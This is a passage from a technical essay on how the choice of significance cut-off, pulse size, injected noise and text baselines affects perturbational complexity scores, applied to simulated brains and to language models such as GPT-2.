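with 4,999 zeros and a 1 in the second word. Three words in 10,000 entries give a score of 0.004. If we make the change at position 1 instead, every entry is 1 and the score is undefined. Neither result depends on what the model has learned or what the text is about.

Silent units are an exception. Many artificial networks use rectified units, which output 0 whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's total input is negative in both runs, the difference between its outputs is 0 even though the perturbation reached it. The matrix then has gaps that the wiring does not explain. If different units are silent at different steps, these gaps can form an irregular pattern and raise the score considerably. But the ordinary input alone can silence a unit, so a high score obtained this way need not come from a complex response to the pulse.

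### Trading pulse size against the cut-off

The effect of a cut-off on the chain's score depends on the size of the pulse. With a pulse of 2, every value in the table doubles. A cut-off of 0.4 then marks the same entries that 0.2 marked before, so the score at that cut-off is 1.09 instead of 1.44. In any linear network, multiplying the pulse by some factor has the same effect on the matrix as dividing the cut-off by that factor. Reporting a cut-off of 0.2 therefore doesn't specify the measurement unless the pulse size is also given.

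Expressing the cut-off as a fraction of the pulse size makes a linear network's score independent of pulse size, but this works only approximately, or not at all, when the units are nonlinear.

A rectified unit whose total input is −0.3 in the undisturbed run outputs 0. A perturbation that adds 0.25 leaves the input below zero, so the output doesn't change and lowering the cut-off can't reveal a response. A perturbation twice as large raises both the input and the output to 0.2.

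Saturation distorts the pattern in another way. Many networks pass each unit's input through the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that flattens as it approaches 1. If a pulse changes one unit's input from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 0.1, their outputs rise to 0.76 and 0.10. Doubling the pulse raises the outputs to 0.96 and 0.20, so the weak response nearly doubles while the strong one grows by about a quarter. Changing the cut-off cannot reproduce this effect because it does not affect the ratio between the two responses.

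For very small pulses, a smooth nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one, and the exchange between pulse size and cut-off holds well for a limited number of steps. An experimenter can test this by halving the pulse and the cut-off together. If the matrix stays the same, the pulse is probably in the linear range; otherwise, the score applies only to that pulse size.

As noted earlier, human scores did not depend on the strength of the pulse over a twofold range. This would show that PCI tolerates a twofold change in its cut-off if brains were linear. Since they are not, it is only indirect evidence, though still encouraging for the human measure. The chain lacks this stability, and a twofold change in the cut-off takes its score from 1.44 to 1.09.

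Experiments on rats gave similar results. In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) stimulated the cortex directly with currents of 40, 60, 80 and 100 microamperes. They used a variant of PCI that counts changes of state in the response instead of compressing a binary matrix. Their measures depended on the intensity and site of stimulation, but the score fell at every intensity when the rats went from waking to propofol anaesthesia.

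Sanz Perl, Escrichs and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-dependent perturbation of whole-brain model working in different regimes*, applied perturbations of several strengths to a simulated brain. They kept the cut-off at two standard deviations and subtracted the PCI before the perturbation from the PCI after it, which yields a curve of scores across strengths. The same design would suit a deterministic network, which has no natural pulse size.

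### Published evidence on the cut-off

Studies that report PCI for the same response at several cut-offs are hard to find. Studies usually use one significance level, and that level varies between them. *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025) used a 5% level to compute PCI for a simulated brain, whereas Casali used 1%.

If 3,004 independent sources had bell-curve noise, moving from a 1% to a 5% significance level would lower the corrected cut-off by only about 8%, from about 4.7 to 4.3 standard deviations. The effect on the score depends on how many values lie between the old and new cut-offs. In the chain, lowering the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.184 changes nothing, because no values lie between them. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.368 adds three entries of 0.375, and the score drops from 1.44 to 1.24.

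Some systems have a natural gap for the cut-off. In the simulated brain of *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, each region switches between a low and a high firing rate. The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.7 by looking at the activity, aiming to mark the high state with few errors. When two states are far apart, a small change to a cut-off between them should reclassify few entries. The chain's values shrink gradually from 1 to 0.008, without such a gap.

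Boly and colleagues report the most striking numbers, although they varied the baseline rather than the significance level. Six volunteers watched four minutes of a silent Charlie Chaplin film 30 times. They also watched versions with the segments in random order and with the pixels scrambled into "TV noise". The researchers marked where brain activity differed significantly from a baseline at each moment, then counted Lempel-Ziv words. They did this once with activity during a black screen as the baseline and once with each sequence's own average.

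| Baseline | Film, one volunteer | TV noise, same volunteer | TV noise, average of six (share of each person's highest count) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black screen | 16,368 | 7,176 | 0.59 |
| Sequence average | 1,549 | 10 | 0.05 |

For this volunteer, the same recordings of TV noise gave about 700 times as many words against one baseline as against the other. A steady response to flickering dots differs from the response to a black screen but not from its own average, so using that average as the baseline removes it. On average across the six volunteers, the film had the highest count and TV noise the lowest with both baselines, but the size of the gap changed enormously. A claim about how much more complex one response is than another would therefore need much more support than a claim about which is more complex.

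Researchers disagree about how much Lempel-Ziv scores generally depend on the cut-off. *Comment on 'Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure'* (2013) advises caution because the result depends on the cut-off, the sampling period and the length of the recording, but it leaves the exact dependence for others to work out. *Ketamine and sleep modulate neural complexity dynamics in cats* describes such measures as remarkably robust to how a signal is converted into symbols, and it splits each signal at zero after removing its trend.

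Both can be right, because they concern different parts of the range of p1. A spontaneous signal that swings around zero spends about half its time on each side, so p1 is near 0.5, where H is almost flat. If a shifted cut-off lowers p1 from 0.5 to 0.4, the divisor falls by only 3%. An evoked response in a deterministic network usually isn't balanced around a central value in this way. Most of its values may be tiny, and a moderate shift in the cut-off can lower p1 from 0.10 to 0.02, which cuts the divisor by 70%. The word count also falls, but in a small matrix the fixed overhead keeps it from falling as far. Robustness found in spontaneous EEG is therefore weak evidence that a network's evoked response would score the same at another cut-off.

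## Simulated brains: adding random noise to create a baseline

An experimenter who doesn't want to choose a cut-off directly can add noise to the network and use the human test to set one. Researchers who simulate whole brains can do this easily, because their models usually contain random input for other reasons. Artificial networks have no such input, so the experimenter has to decide how much noise to add and where.

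### A simulated brain that wakes and sleeps

*A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* presents TVB-AdEx, a model that divides the cortex into 68 regions and connects them according to a scan of one person's nerve fibres. Each region contains excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the model tracks their average firing rates instead of simulating every cell. Each region receives random input with an amplitude of about 0.1 Hz, which represents small spontaneous currents at the synapses.

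The researchers switch the model between waking and sleep by changing its adaptation, the tendency of neurons to become less excitable as they fire. With no adaptation, the regions fire irregularly and largely out of step, as in wakefulness. With adaptation set to 60 picoamperes (pA), the whole cortex swings between activity and near-silence, as in deep sleep. The sleep-like state depends on the noise, because random input pushes the neurons back into activity after they fall silent and recover.

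To compute PCI, the researchers adapted the human procedure:

1. Stimulate the right premotor cortex for 50 milliseconds at a random moment, and repeat this with fresh noise in every trial.
2. Align the trials and keep the 300 milliseconds before and after the stimulus began.
3. Rescale the firing rates using the mean and standard deviation of the activity before the stimulus.
4. Shuffle the pre-stimulus values in time, 500 times, and set the cut-off from the largest absolute values found across a series of 20 trials.
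5. In each trial, mark a region 1 whenever its firing rate after the stimulus exceeds the cut-off, and compute a score for that trial.

The last step differs from the human procedure, which averages the trials before marking anything. Here each trial gets its own matrix, which still contains that trial's noise. The article does not specify whether the program averages the 20 shuffled trials before looking for the largest value. If it doesn't, the shuffling has no effect, because reordering a set of numbers doesn't change the largest one. If it does, the noise that determines the cut-off is about 4.5 (√20) times smaller than the noise in the single trials, so ordinary fluctuations would often exceed the cut-off.

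The researchers ran 40 simulations for each combination of four adaptation levels and three stimulus sizes (0.1, 1 and 10 times the noise amplitude). PCI was typically higher at low adaptation and dropped sharply between 40 and 60 pA. Scores in the sleep-like state also varied more from run to run. The two states differed most clearly with the weaker stimuli.

The model therefore scores higher in the waking state than in the sleep-like state, as people do on PCI. But some of the gap may come from the baseline instead of the response. Slow waves greatly increase the standard deviation of the firing rates, and step 3 divides by it, so the same response gets a smaller value in the sleep-like state. Scoring both states with one fixed cut-off could test this.

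Spontaneous activity may also contribute to the score. A stimulus a tenth the size of the noise is hard to detect in a single trial, yet every trial gets a score. Running the same analysis without a stimulus would show how much of the score comes from background activity. Sanz Perl and colleagues subtracted a background score to correct for this, although they too scored each run and then averaged the scores.

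The differences between adaptation levels were highly significant (p < 0.0001), but as with the reef model, a simulation's p-value means little on its own. The spread of scores between runs is more informative. A later study, *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, uses the same kind of model and simulates anaesthesia by changing how synapses work. It plots a separate score for each of 60 noise seeds per condition. (A seed is the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random numbers.) *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain*, a review by Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues (2025), reports that PCI fell in these models whenever activity switched to slow waves.

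### A simulated PCI without a noise test

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* uses noise differently. Each of the 84 regions in its model can settle into a high or a low firing rate, and noise makes the regions switch between the two. The researchers varied the strength of the noise and the coupling, which scales all connections between regions.

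At a coupling of 0.27, the regions act mostly independently. Weak noise (a standard deviation of 0.022) leaves most of them in the low state, while stronger noise (0.056) activates them more often but without coordination. At a coupling of 0.65, the regions keep one another in a stable pattern, with most of them in the high state. At intermediate values (a coupling of about 0.56 and noise of 0.036), activity spreads in cascades of many sizes and durations.

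The noise doesn't affect the cut-off, which is the fixed firing rate of 0.7 described earlier. A region is scored 1 whenever it is in its high state, whether or not the stimulus put it there. To isolate the effect of the stimulus, they repeated each simulation with the same noise seed but no stimulus, then divided the normalized complexity of the stimulated run by that of the unstimulated run. The result is the simulated PCI, or sPCI. An sPCI of 1 means that the stimulus didn't change the complexity.

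This ratio can miss a large response. If a stimulus only delays a cascade by a second, many entries in the matrix change, but the two runs are about equally complex, so sPCI stays near 1. Subtracting the twin's activity, as in the chain of four units, would show the difference.

sPCI stayed close to 1 far from the intermediate regime. Within that regime, it peaked at a coupling of about 0.55, where a stimulus could increase complexity fivefold. It also reached its lowest values there, well below 1, because a stimulus can break up a cascade as well as start one. Destexhe and colleagues report that the model responded best with slightly less noise than it needed for the richest spontaneous activity, and they suggest that the stimulus makes up for the missing input.

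The comparison between regimes is flawed, however, because the researchers reported the highest sPCI from all the trials in each regime but ran many more trials near the peak. They stimulated each of 17 regions 140 times near the peak and 6 times elsewhere, so the maximums come from 2,380 and 102 trials respectively. A larger sample tends to have a higher maximum. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the expected maximum would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with 102 trials and 3.5 with 2,380. That would raise the highest score's distance above 1 by about 40%, which is far too little to turn a value near 1 into 5. The peak is probably real, but its height is uncertain.

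The published reviews of *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* raise other objections. One reviewer thought taking the maximum over stimulated regions reduced a network phenomenon to the activity of a single region. The researchers replied that they stimulate one region at a time but always score the whole network. The same reviewer asked them to distinguish PCI from sPCI more clearly and suggested releasing the code and data. The other reviewer objected that the researchers had identified cascades by eye and hadn't shown clearly where the model was operating. The researchers added a numerical measure of cascades and marked the operating point, and both reviewers accepted the revision. Neither reviewer questioned the cut-off of 0.7, which the researchers had also chosen by eye.

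The researchers name the time window as a major limitation, since they score ten seconds of activity while the human response lasts a few hundred milliseconds. They defend their use of noise by arguing that it keeps the model moving between its possible states without changing the states themselves. Even if this is right, noise affects how often the model visits each state, which affects the complexity of a run.

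### How recording noise sets the cut-off

The simplest way to add noise to an artificial network's responses is to add random numbers to the recordings and leave the network itself unchanged. The experimenter computes the exact difference d(i,t) between a perturbed run and its twin, then makes K copies of it to serve as trials, adding independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s to each copy.

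Averaging K copies leaves d unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to s/√K, known as the standard error. If the experimenter marks an entry 1 when its average is more than z standard errors from zero, the cut-off is

cut-off = z s / √K.

With z = 4 and s = 0.5, 100 trials give a cut-off of 4 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.2, and 25 trials give 0.4. These are two of the cut-offs used for the four-unit chain. The table shows how the chain's score changes with the number of trials if we apply each cut-off to the exact values of d.

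| Trials | Cut-off | Entries at 1 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | undefined |
| 25 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 16 | 1.09 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.31 |
| More than 65,536 | below 0.008 | 26 | 1.35 |

The chain and its response are the same in every row. With enough trials, the cut-off falls below every nonzero value, and the matrix again shows only the wiring. A computer can produce 65,536 copies of 32 numbers almost instantly, so only the experimenter's choice of trial count keeps the cut-off from falling that far.

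The cut-off also depends on the noise level, s. A standard deviation of 0.05 with one trial, 0.5 with 100 trials and 5 with 10,000 trials all give a cut-off of 0.2. The formula applies to real brains too, but experimenters cannot choose their noise level freely, and the number of trials, K, is limited by how many pulses a volunteer will tolerate. In a simulation the experimenter can choose both s and K, so they might as well choose the cut-off of 0.2 directly.

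Choosing the cut-off directly would also be more accurate. With 100 trials, the average still contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and many of the chain's values lie close to the cut-off. A true value of 0.25 is scored 1 about 84% of the time, and a true value of 0.156 about 19% of the time. If the noise is independent in every entry, the matrix will match the exact one in only about 18% of repetitions. An experimenter who uses recording noise should therefore repeat the whole procedure and report the spread of scores.

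If the experimenter adds independent noise to both the perturbed run and its twin, rather than only one, the noise in their difference is √2 times as large, and it takes 200 trials instead of 100 to reach a cut-off of 0.2. The value of z should depend on the size of the matrix. At z = 4, noise alone exceeds the cut-off in about one entry in 16,000, which is negligible for 32 entries but would put about 20 false 1s in a matrix of human size.

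### Noise that travels through the network

Noise can instead be added to the network's states, so that each unit passes its random disturbance on to other units. Ecologists make a similar distinction between measurement error and process error. White and colleagues describe how researchers use simulations with both kinds of error to work out how many observations a field study would need.

Suppose we add fresh noise with a standard deviation of s to every unit in the chain at every step. Unit 0 keeps half of its value each time, so half of the previous step's noise is still there, along with a quarter of the noise from the step before that. The variances add up to

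s² (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4s²/3,

and the standard deviation settles at about 1.15s. The later units also receive noise from the units before them. Their standard deviations settle at 1.44s, 1.62s and 1.75s.

We subtract the noise-free undisturbed run from the average of the perturbed runs. We set each unit's cut-off from its own noise, so with z = 4, s = 0.5 and 100 trials, the cut-off differs from unit to unit.

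| Unit | Cut-off with recording noise | Cut-off with state noise | Largest response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Unit 3 no longer gets any 1s, because its noise has built up while the pulse has spread out. The number of 1s falls from 16 to 8, and the score rises from 1.09 to 1.35. The average response hasn't changed, because zero-mean noise averages out in a linear network.

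In other networks, noise can grow much faster. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that apply the same few layers repeatedly. In the standard design, the output of each pass becomes the input to the next. If one pass can at most double the difference between two inputs, eight passes can multiply it by up to 256. In their modified design, the next input is a mixture of the previous input and output, with the output's share increasing from pass to pass. Their formula then gives a limit of 9. When they added noise to the initial input of both models, the modified model's final output changed less at every noise level they tried. The same amount of noise could therefore produce very different cut-offs in two networks with similar abilities.

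State noise can also change the response. The rectified unit described earlier has a total input of −0.3, so a perturbation of 0.25 doesn't change its output. With noise of standard deviation 0.3 added, the input sometimes rises above zero, and the perturbation makes this more likely. The unit's average output is then 0.025 without the perturbation and 0.096 with it, which is a response of about 0.07.

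Brains seem to benefit from a similar effect. Destexhe and colleagues argue that constant synaptic bombardment makes a neuron highly responsive. They describe a model of the cortex and thalamus in which this noise and the connections between cells together make weak inputs easier to detect and dampen strong ones. Responses that depend on noise are therefore part of what researchers want to measure in a brain model. An artificial network that normally runs without noise has such responses only if the experimenter adds noise.

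### Giving both runs the same noise

An experimenter who adds noise to the network's states must decide whether to use the same random numbers in the perturbed and unperturbed runs. If the noise is independent, the two runs differ even before the perturbation. That difference provides a baseline, so the experimenter can then apply the bootstrap used for human brains in much the same way.

With the same noise in both runs, the difference before the perturbation is exactly zero. In a linear network, it also stays unaffected by the noise afterwards. If each step multiplies the activity x(t) by a fixed matrix of weights A and adds noise e(t), the two runs follow

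x(t+1) = A x(t) + e(t) and x′(t+1) = A x′(t) + e(t),

so their difference follows

d(t+1) = A d(t).

The noise has disappeared from the equation, so however strong it is, every trial gives the same d as a network with no noise. The standard deviation between trials is zero, and the cut-off returns to zero. An experimenter could easily cause this by accident by resetting the random number generator to the same seed before each run.

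In a nonlinear network, the noise doesn't cancel completely because the same perturbation has different effects in different states. The rectified unit responds when the noise has pushed its input close to or above zero, and otherwise its output stays at zero. With shared noise, its response in a single trial lies between 0 and 0.25. The average is still 0.07, but estimating it takes far fewer trials than with independent noise because the two runs fluctuate together.

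Shared noise is therefore a good way to measure how much a response depends on the network's state when the perturbation arrives. The experimenter can run many pairs, each with a different seed, and compare a unit's average response with its spread across pairs. But this spread comes from the response itself, so it isn't a pre-pulse baseline. A unit with a tiny but identical response in every pair would pass any test based on the spread.

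### Choosing how much noise to add

One option is to match the variability of a real brain, which makes sense for a brain model because researchers can compare its output with recordings. The model in *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* has 998 connected nodes and noise in all three of its equations. Its main rhythm was about 22 Hz by default. The researchers slowed the model until this rhythm was close to 12 Hz, within the alpha range of a resting brain, and rescaled the noise to match the new speed. A brief stimulus spread further in the slower version and evoked a more complex response.

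The tuning changed several things besides the noise, so it doesn't show what the noise alone did. It gives the researchers an outside standard, but a language model has nothing comparable. Its units have no alpha rhythm, and their activity isn't measured in volts or spikes per second. An experimenter could copy a ratio from the human data, such as the size of the noise relative to the evoked response, but then the cut-off would depend on the response being tested.

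A second option is to make the noise a fixed share of the network's ordinary activity. Li and colleagues did this to test how well their models tolerate disturbance. For each token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes as a unit, they computed the root mean square (RMS) of the activations. This is the square root of their average squared value. They then added noise with a standard deviation of

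s = ρ × RMS,

and tried values of ρ from 0.03 to 10 on the initial input. This solves the problem of units. If we multiply all activations in a layer by 10, the noise increases tenfold too, and its relative effect stays the same.

A single RMS value for a whole layer can be misleading, though. If 99 units have an activation of 1 and one unit has an activation of 100, the RMS is about 10, so even ρ = 0.1 gives every unit noise with a standard deviation of about 1. That is about as large as the activation of each of the 99 units but only 1% of the activation of the remaining unit. Computing s separately for each unit over many inputs would avoid this.

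The scale can also change as a signal passes through the network. By the eighth pass, the RMS had grown to about five times its first-pass value in the standard looped model and fallen to about two thirds of it in the modified model. The experimenter still has to choose ρ, and using the same ρ in every pass would make the absolute noise grow in the standard model and shrink in the modified one.

The third option is to use the largest noise that leaves the network's performance intact, which ties the noise level to something the network does. The experimenter raises ρ until the network makes noticeably more mistakes, then uses a value just below that point. This limit can vary a lot between models. When Li and colleagues added noise at ρ = 0.5 to the output of every pass, the standard model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose to about 17 times its original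 value, while the modified model's rose to about 1.8 times. Both increases are too large for performance to count as intact, so the limit for both models lies below 0.5, but the modified model can clearly tolerate more noise.

A drawback of this rule is that a network that tolerates more noise gets a higher cut-off, even if its response to the perturbation is the same. For example, two copies of the chain might have different output stages, one that tolerates recording noise of 0.5 and one that tolerates 1. With z = 4 and 100 trials, their cut-offs would be 0.2 and 0.4, and their scores would be 1.09 and 1.44, entirely because of the output stages. The experimenter also has to decide which task to use and how much loss of performance to accept.

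Of the three, the performance rule is the easiest to defend for an artificial network, but mainly as an upper limit, because noise above that level visibly changes what the network does. The experimenter still has to pick a value below the limit, and should report scores for several noise levels and trial counts.

### Whether the noisy network is the right one to score

The argument for injected noise is that an effect should count only if it survives some disturbance. A difference of one ten-billionth would be undetectable in any physical system with ordinary fluctuations. Human PCI excludes such effects, so a network score that includes them measures something else. Adding noise to the states also tests the whole path from the perturbed unit to the recorded one, which a fixed cut-off does not.

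This argument works better for nonlinear networks than for linear ones. In a linear network, noise hides an effect without destroying it, and enough trials will reveal an effect of any size. "Surviving disturbance" then means only that the effect is detectable in the number of trials the experimenter chose. In a nonlinear network, noise can weaken an effect, for example by pushing units into a range where they barely respond. It can also create an effect, as it did in the rectified unit.

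The main argument against injected noise is that the scores then describe a different system. Making the noise very weak doesn't solve this, because the cut-off approaches zero as the noise does. The cut-off is largest with a single trial, where it equals z times s, and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the recorded difference. With z = 4, a cut-off of 0.2 requires s to be at least 0.05. If the noise is added to the states, an experimenter therefore can't have both a substantial cut-off and a practically unchanged network, unless the network is insensitive to noise of that size.

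Adding noise to the recording avoids this objection because it leaves the network untouched, but it doesn't test how well the network resists disturbance. The objection hardly applies to the simulated brains, since the noise was part of the model from the start. Even so, Destexhe and colleagues caution that versions of PCI adapted to other kinds of recording can't be used to infer consciousness directly, and treat these versions as tools for studying how networks behave.

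For an artificial network, the experimenter can at least measure how much the noise has changed the system. A twin run without noise gives the exact response, which the experimenter can compare with the average response under noise. If the two agree closely in every unit, the noise has affected the cut-off but not the average response. If they differ, as with the rectified unit's 0 and 0.07, the score applies only to the noisy version.

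## Language models: variation across inputs as a baseline

A language model's activity varies even without injected noise, because different texts produce different activity. An experimenter could use this variation as the baseline. They would run the undisturbed model on many texts, measure how much each unit's activity varies, and score a perturbation's effect on a unit as 1 if it exceeds that variation and 0 otherwise. This method adds no noise to the network and bases the cut-off on the model's own behaviour. However, the experimenter has to choose the texts, and the same effect can score 1 with one set of texts and 0 with another.

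### Computing the cut-off

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token of a text into a long list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates a token's list using the lists of earlier tokens. Each number in the list can serve as a unit. The time steps of the binary response matrix can be successive tokens at one layer or successive layers at one token.

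The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect many texts and cut them to the same number of tokens.
2. Run the undisturbed model on each text and record the activity of every unit.
3. Compute σ(i), the standard deviation of unit i across the texts. Do this separately for each layer, because the typical size of activity changes from layer to layer.
4. Choose a test text and compute d(i,t) from an undisturbed run and its twin.
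5. Mark an entry 1 if the absolute value of d(i,t) is larger than z times σ(i), with z fixed in advance.
6. Count the words in the matrix and normalize the count as usual.

Suppose a perturbation changes one unit's activity by 0.8, and z is 3. The table compares two sets of five texts, using invented activity values.

| Texts | Activity of the unit | σ | Cut-off | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
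| Five recipes | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 1 |
| A recipe, a contract, a poem, a computer program, a match report | 2.0, 0.4, 3.1, −0.5, 1.5 | 1.40 | 4.19 | 0 |

The model, the perturbation and the test text are the same in both rows. Five texts are too few for a real baseline, since the estimate of σ could easily be off by a third. A thousand texts would reduce the typical error to about 2%, but the two cut-offs would still differ, because recipes vary less than a mixture of genres.

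The experimenter should use the standard deviation here, not the standard error, because a cut-off based on the standard error would depend on the amount of data, as it did with recording noise. With 100 texts as varied as the second set, three standard errors would be only 0.42, so the deviation of 0.8 would score 1 after all.

Step 5 tests the change in a unit's activity rather than its new value. Testing the new value would show whether the unit has reached an unusual state, but not how strongly it responded. With the mixed texts, the unit has a mean of 1.3, and activity between −1.5 and 4.1 lies within two standard deviations of that mean. A perturbation that moves the unit from 4.0 to 4.2 takes it outside this range, while one that moves it from −1 to 4 does not, although the second change is 25 times as large.

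### Unrelated texts, paraphrases and random token choices

If the baseline consists of unrelated texts, an effect counts only when it is large compared with the usual differences between subjects and genres. A perturbation could therefore move the model's activity from a state typical of recipes to one typical of poems and still produce few 1s.

A baseline of paraphrases is less demanding, because the texts differ only in wording. An effect counts if it is larger than the effect of rewording the text. This threshold is easier to interpret, but paraphrases rarely have the same number of tokens, so the tenth token of one has no counterpart in another. The experimenter could compare only the last token of each paraphrase, but this would leave out the variation at all other positions.

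In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and followed the effects through the layers of GPT-2. Replacing or shuffling whole tokens leaves their number unchanged, but typing errors and synonyms can change how the tokenizer divides the text, which shifts all the tokens that follow. They cut every passage to 128 tokens, but warn that this only makes the tables of activations the same size and doesn't align the words.

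Their results also show that swapping words for synonyms from a dictionary database raised GPT-2's perplexity by about a third at a swap rate of 5%, and about 4.5-fold at 30%. A baseline made from automatic synonym swaps would therefore include the model's response to odd wording, and the cut-off would probably be too high.

The variation can also come from random token choices. A transformer computes a probability for every possible next token, and separate software then picks one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls the pick. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures give improbable tokens a better chance. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and a unit's activity is 0 after the first token and 1 after the second. With z = 2, the cut-offs are:

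| Temperature | Probability of the second token | σ | Cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

A deviation of 0.5 would score 1 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0 at a temperature of 1, although temperature does not alter the network. The cut-off also depends on how predictable the text is. If the prompt asks for the same word repeatedly, nearly all continuations will be identical, and even tiny effects will exceed the cut-off.

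Continuations of one prompt share all its tokens, so their variation is exactly zero until the first new token and grows after that. Computing σ separately for each position would therefore give a cut-off that starts at zero and rises, so a steady effect could score 1 at early positions and 0 at later ones.

These sources of variation are easy to mix by accident. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded 128 units of GPT-2-medium while it generated 256 tokens. They ran 15 trials in each of five conditions. For each trial they drew one of ten prompts at random, allowing repeats, so 15 trials include only about eight different prompts on average. They also sampled the tokens at random, and they acknowledge that the variation between trials reflects both the prompt and the sampling.

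An experimenter can separate variation between prompts from variation due to sampling by generating several continuations of each prompt. The total variance is the variance between the prompts' averages plus the average variance within prompts. If these are 4 and 1, the standard deviation is 2.24 for both sources combined and 1 for sampling alone. With z = 3, the cut-offs are 6.7 and 3, so an effect of 5 exceeds the cut-off for sampling alone but not the combined one.

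### Varied content raises the cut-off

Variation across texts has a standard deviation, as noise does, but it consists of the model's responses to their content.

Suppose one unit has an activity of 5 in French text and 0 in English. If a share f of the texts is French, its standard deviation is

σ = 5 √(f(1 − f)).

With z = 3, the cut-off is 1.5 when 1% of the texts are French, 4.5 when 10% are, and 7.5 when half are. If a perturbation switches this unit fully on while the model reads English, the change of 5 scores 1 in the first two cases and 0 in the third. Once French makes up more than about 13% of the texts, the cut-off is larger than the unit's entire range, so even a complete switch between languages scores 0.

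This works against PCI's aim of rewarding differentiation. A model whose units distinguish many kinds of content will vary more across texts, so it will get higher cut-offs and have fewer effects marked 1. In their experiment with the Chaplin film, Boly and colleagues treated the variety of responses to changing content as a sign of differentiation, but under the prompt baseline the same kind of variety makes it harder for an effect to count as significant.

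Choosing a narrower set of texts lowers the threshold, but there is no natural place to stop. The experimenter could go from all texts to English texts, then to recipes, then to bread recipes. With a single text, there is no variation across inputs, and the threshold is zero.

The method still has a clear advantage over an arbitrary threshold such as 0.2. It measures each effect against how much that unit usually varies between specified texts, which the experimenter has to publish along with the score. Comparing two models remains difficult because the same texts may resemble one model's training data more than the other's, for example if one was trained mostly on computer code.

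### When two runs produce different words

So far, the perturbed and undisturbed runs have read the same text. When the model generates text, a perturbation can change which token the software picks, and from then on the runs read different text.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, show how this happens in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They added a tiny random perturbation to the numbers that represent the prompt and set the temperature to 0, so that sampling could not separate the runs. In about 90% of pairs of runs, both runs first produced identical tokens, and the difference in their activity sometimes shrank. After the first differing token, the two runs were continuing different texts, and the difference in activity jumped and soon levelled off.

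Once the perturbation changes a token, the experimenter can no longer compare the two runs step by step. One run may be processing a comma while the other is processing "because", and their activity would differ at that step even without a perturbation. The difference is still an effect of the perturbation, which caused the new text, but it is mostly the ordinary difference between two texts, and anything else that changed the token would also have produced it.

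The difference between two unrelated texts has a standard deviation of √2 times σ. With a normal distribution, about 3.4% of entries would then exceed a cut-off of z = 3, and about 16% would exceed z = 2. If the units and positions varied independently, these 1s would be scattered at random, and a large matrix would score about 1, well above the range for awake people. Correlations between real units would lower the score, but a perturbation that only changed one word could still look extremely complex.

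Giving both runs the same text solves this problem. The experimenter generates a text once with the undisturbed model, then feeds those tokens to both runs instead of letting the perturbed model generate its own. Any difference between the runs must then come from the perturbation as it spreads through the layers and, by attention, to later tokens.

In one condition, Ugail and Howard removed 12 of the 16 attention heads from each of the last four layers of GPT-2-medium. They recorded only from earlier layers, which the removal could affect only by changing the text the model generated and then read. Had both versions of the model read the same tokens, the recordings would have been identical. Instead, their index of dynamical organization averaged 0.41 for the intact model and 0.17 for the damaged one. In the earliest recorded layers the order reversed, with 0.20 for the intact model and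 0.44 for the damaged one. Ugail and Howard suggest that the altered text explains this reversal. Chance may also contribute, since the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

A drawback of forcing the text is that the model's output no longer feeds back into its input. When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes input for the next, and this is the only way activity in its last layers can later influence its early layers. A brain's response to a pulse, by contrast, can circulate freely. Someone who believes such feedback matters to consciousness could reasonably object that a score from forced text leaves out the most relevant part of the response.

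One compromise is to report both the score from forced text and the number of tokens the runs generate freely before they first differ. Jaca and colleagues measured the second quantity and found that it depends on the length of the attention window. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they again stayed together, because identical new tokens filled the window before the perturbation could change any of them. With long windows, they separated after a delay.

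### How published perturbations compare with ordinary variation

The perturbations researchers have used on language models tend to be small compared with the differences between texts, so a prompt baseline could discard most of their effects. Jaca and colleagues made their perturbation nearly as small as the computer's arithmetic could register. With a cut-off based on the differences between texts, the matrix would probably be empty up to the first changed token, even though the perturbation went on to change the rest of the answer.

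They also varied the size of the perturbation. In the middle layers, the response grew almost in proportion to it, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, so doubling the perturbation multiplied the response by about 1.99. Within this range, doubling the pulse has nearly the same effect on which responses pass as halving the cut-off, much as in the four-unit chain, so an experimenter who uses a prompt baseline still has to choose the pulse size.

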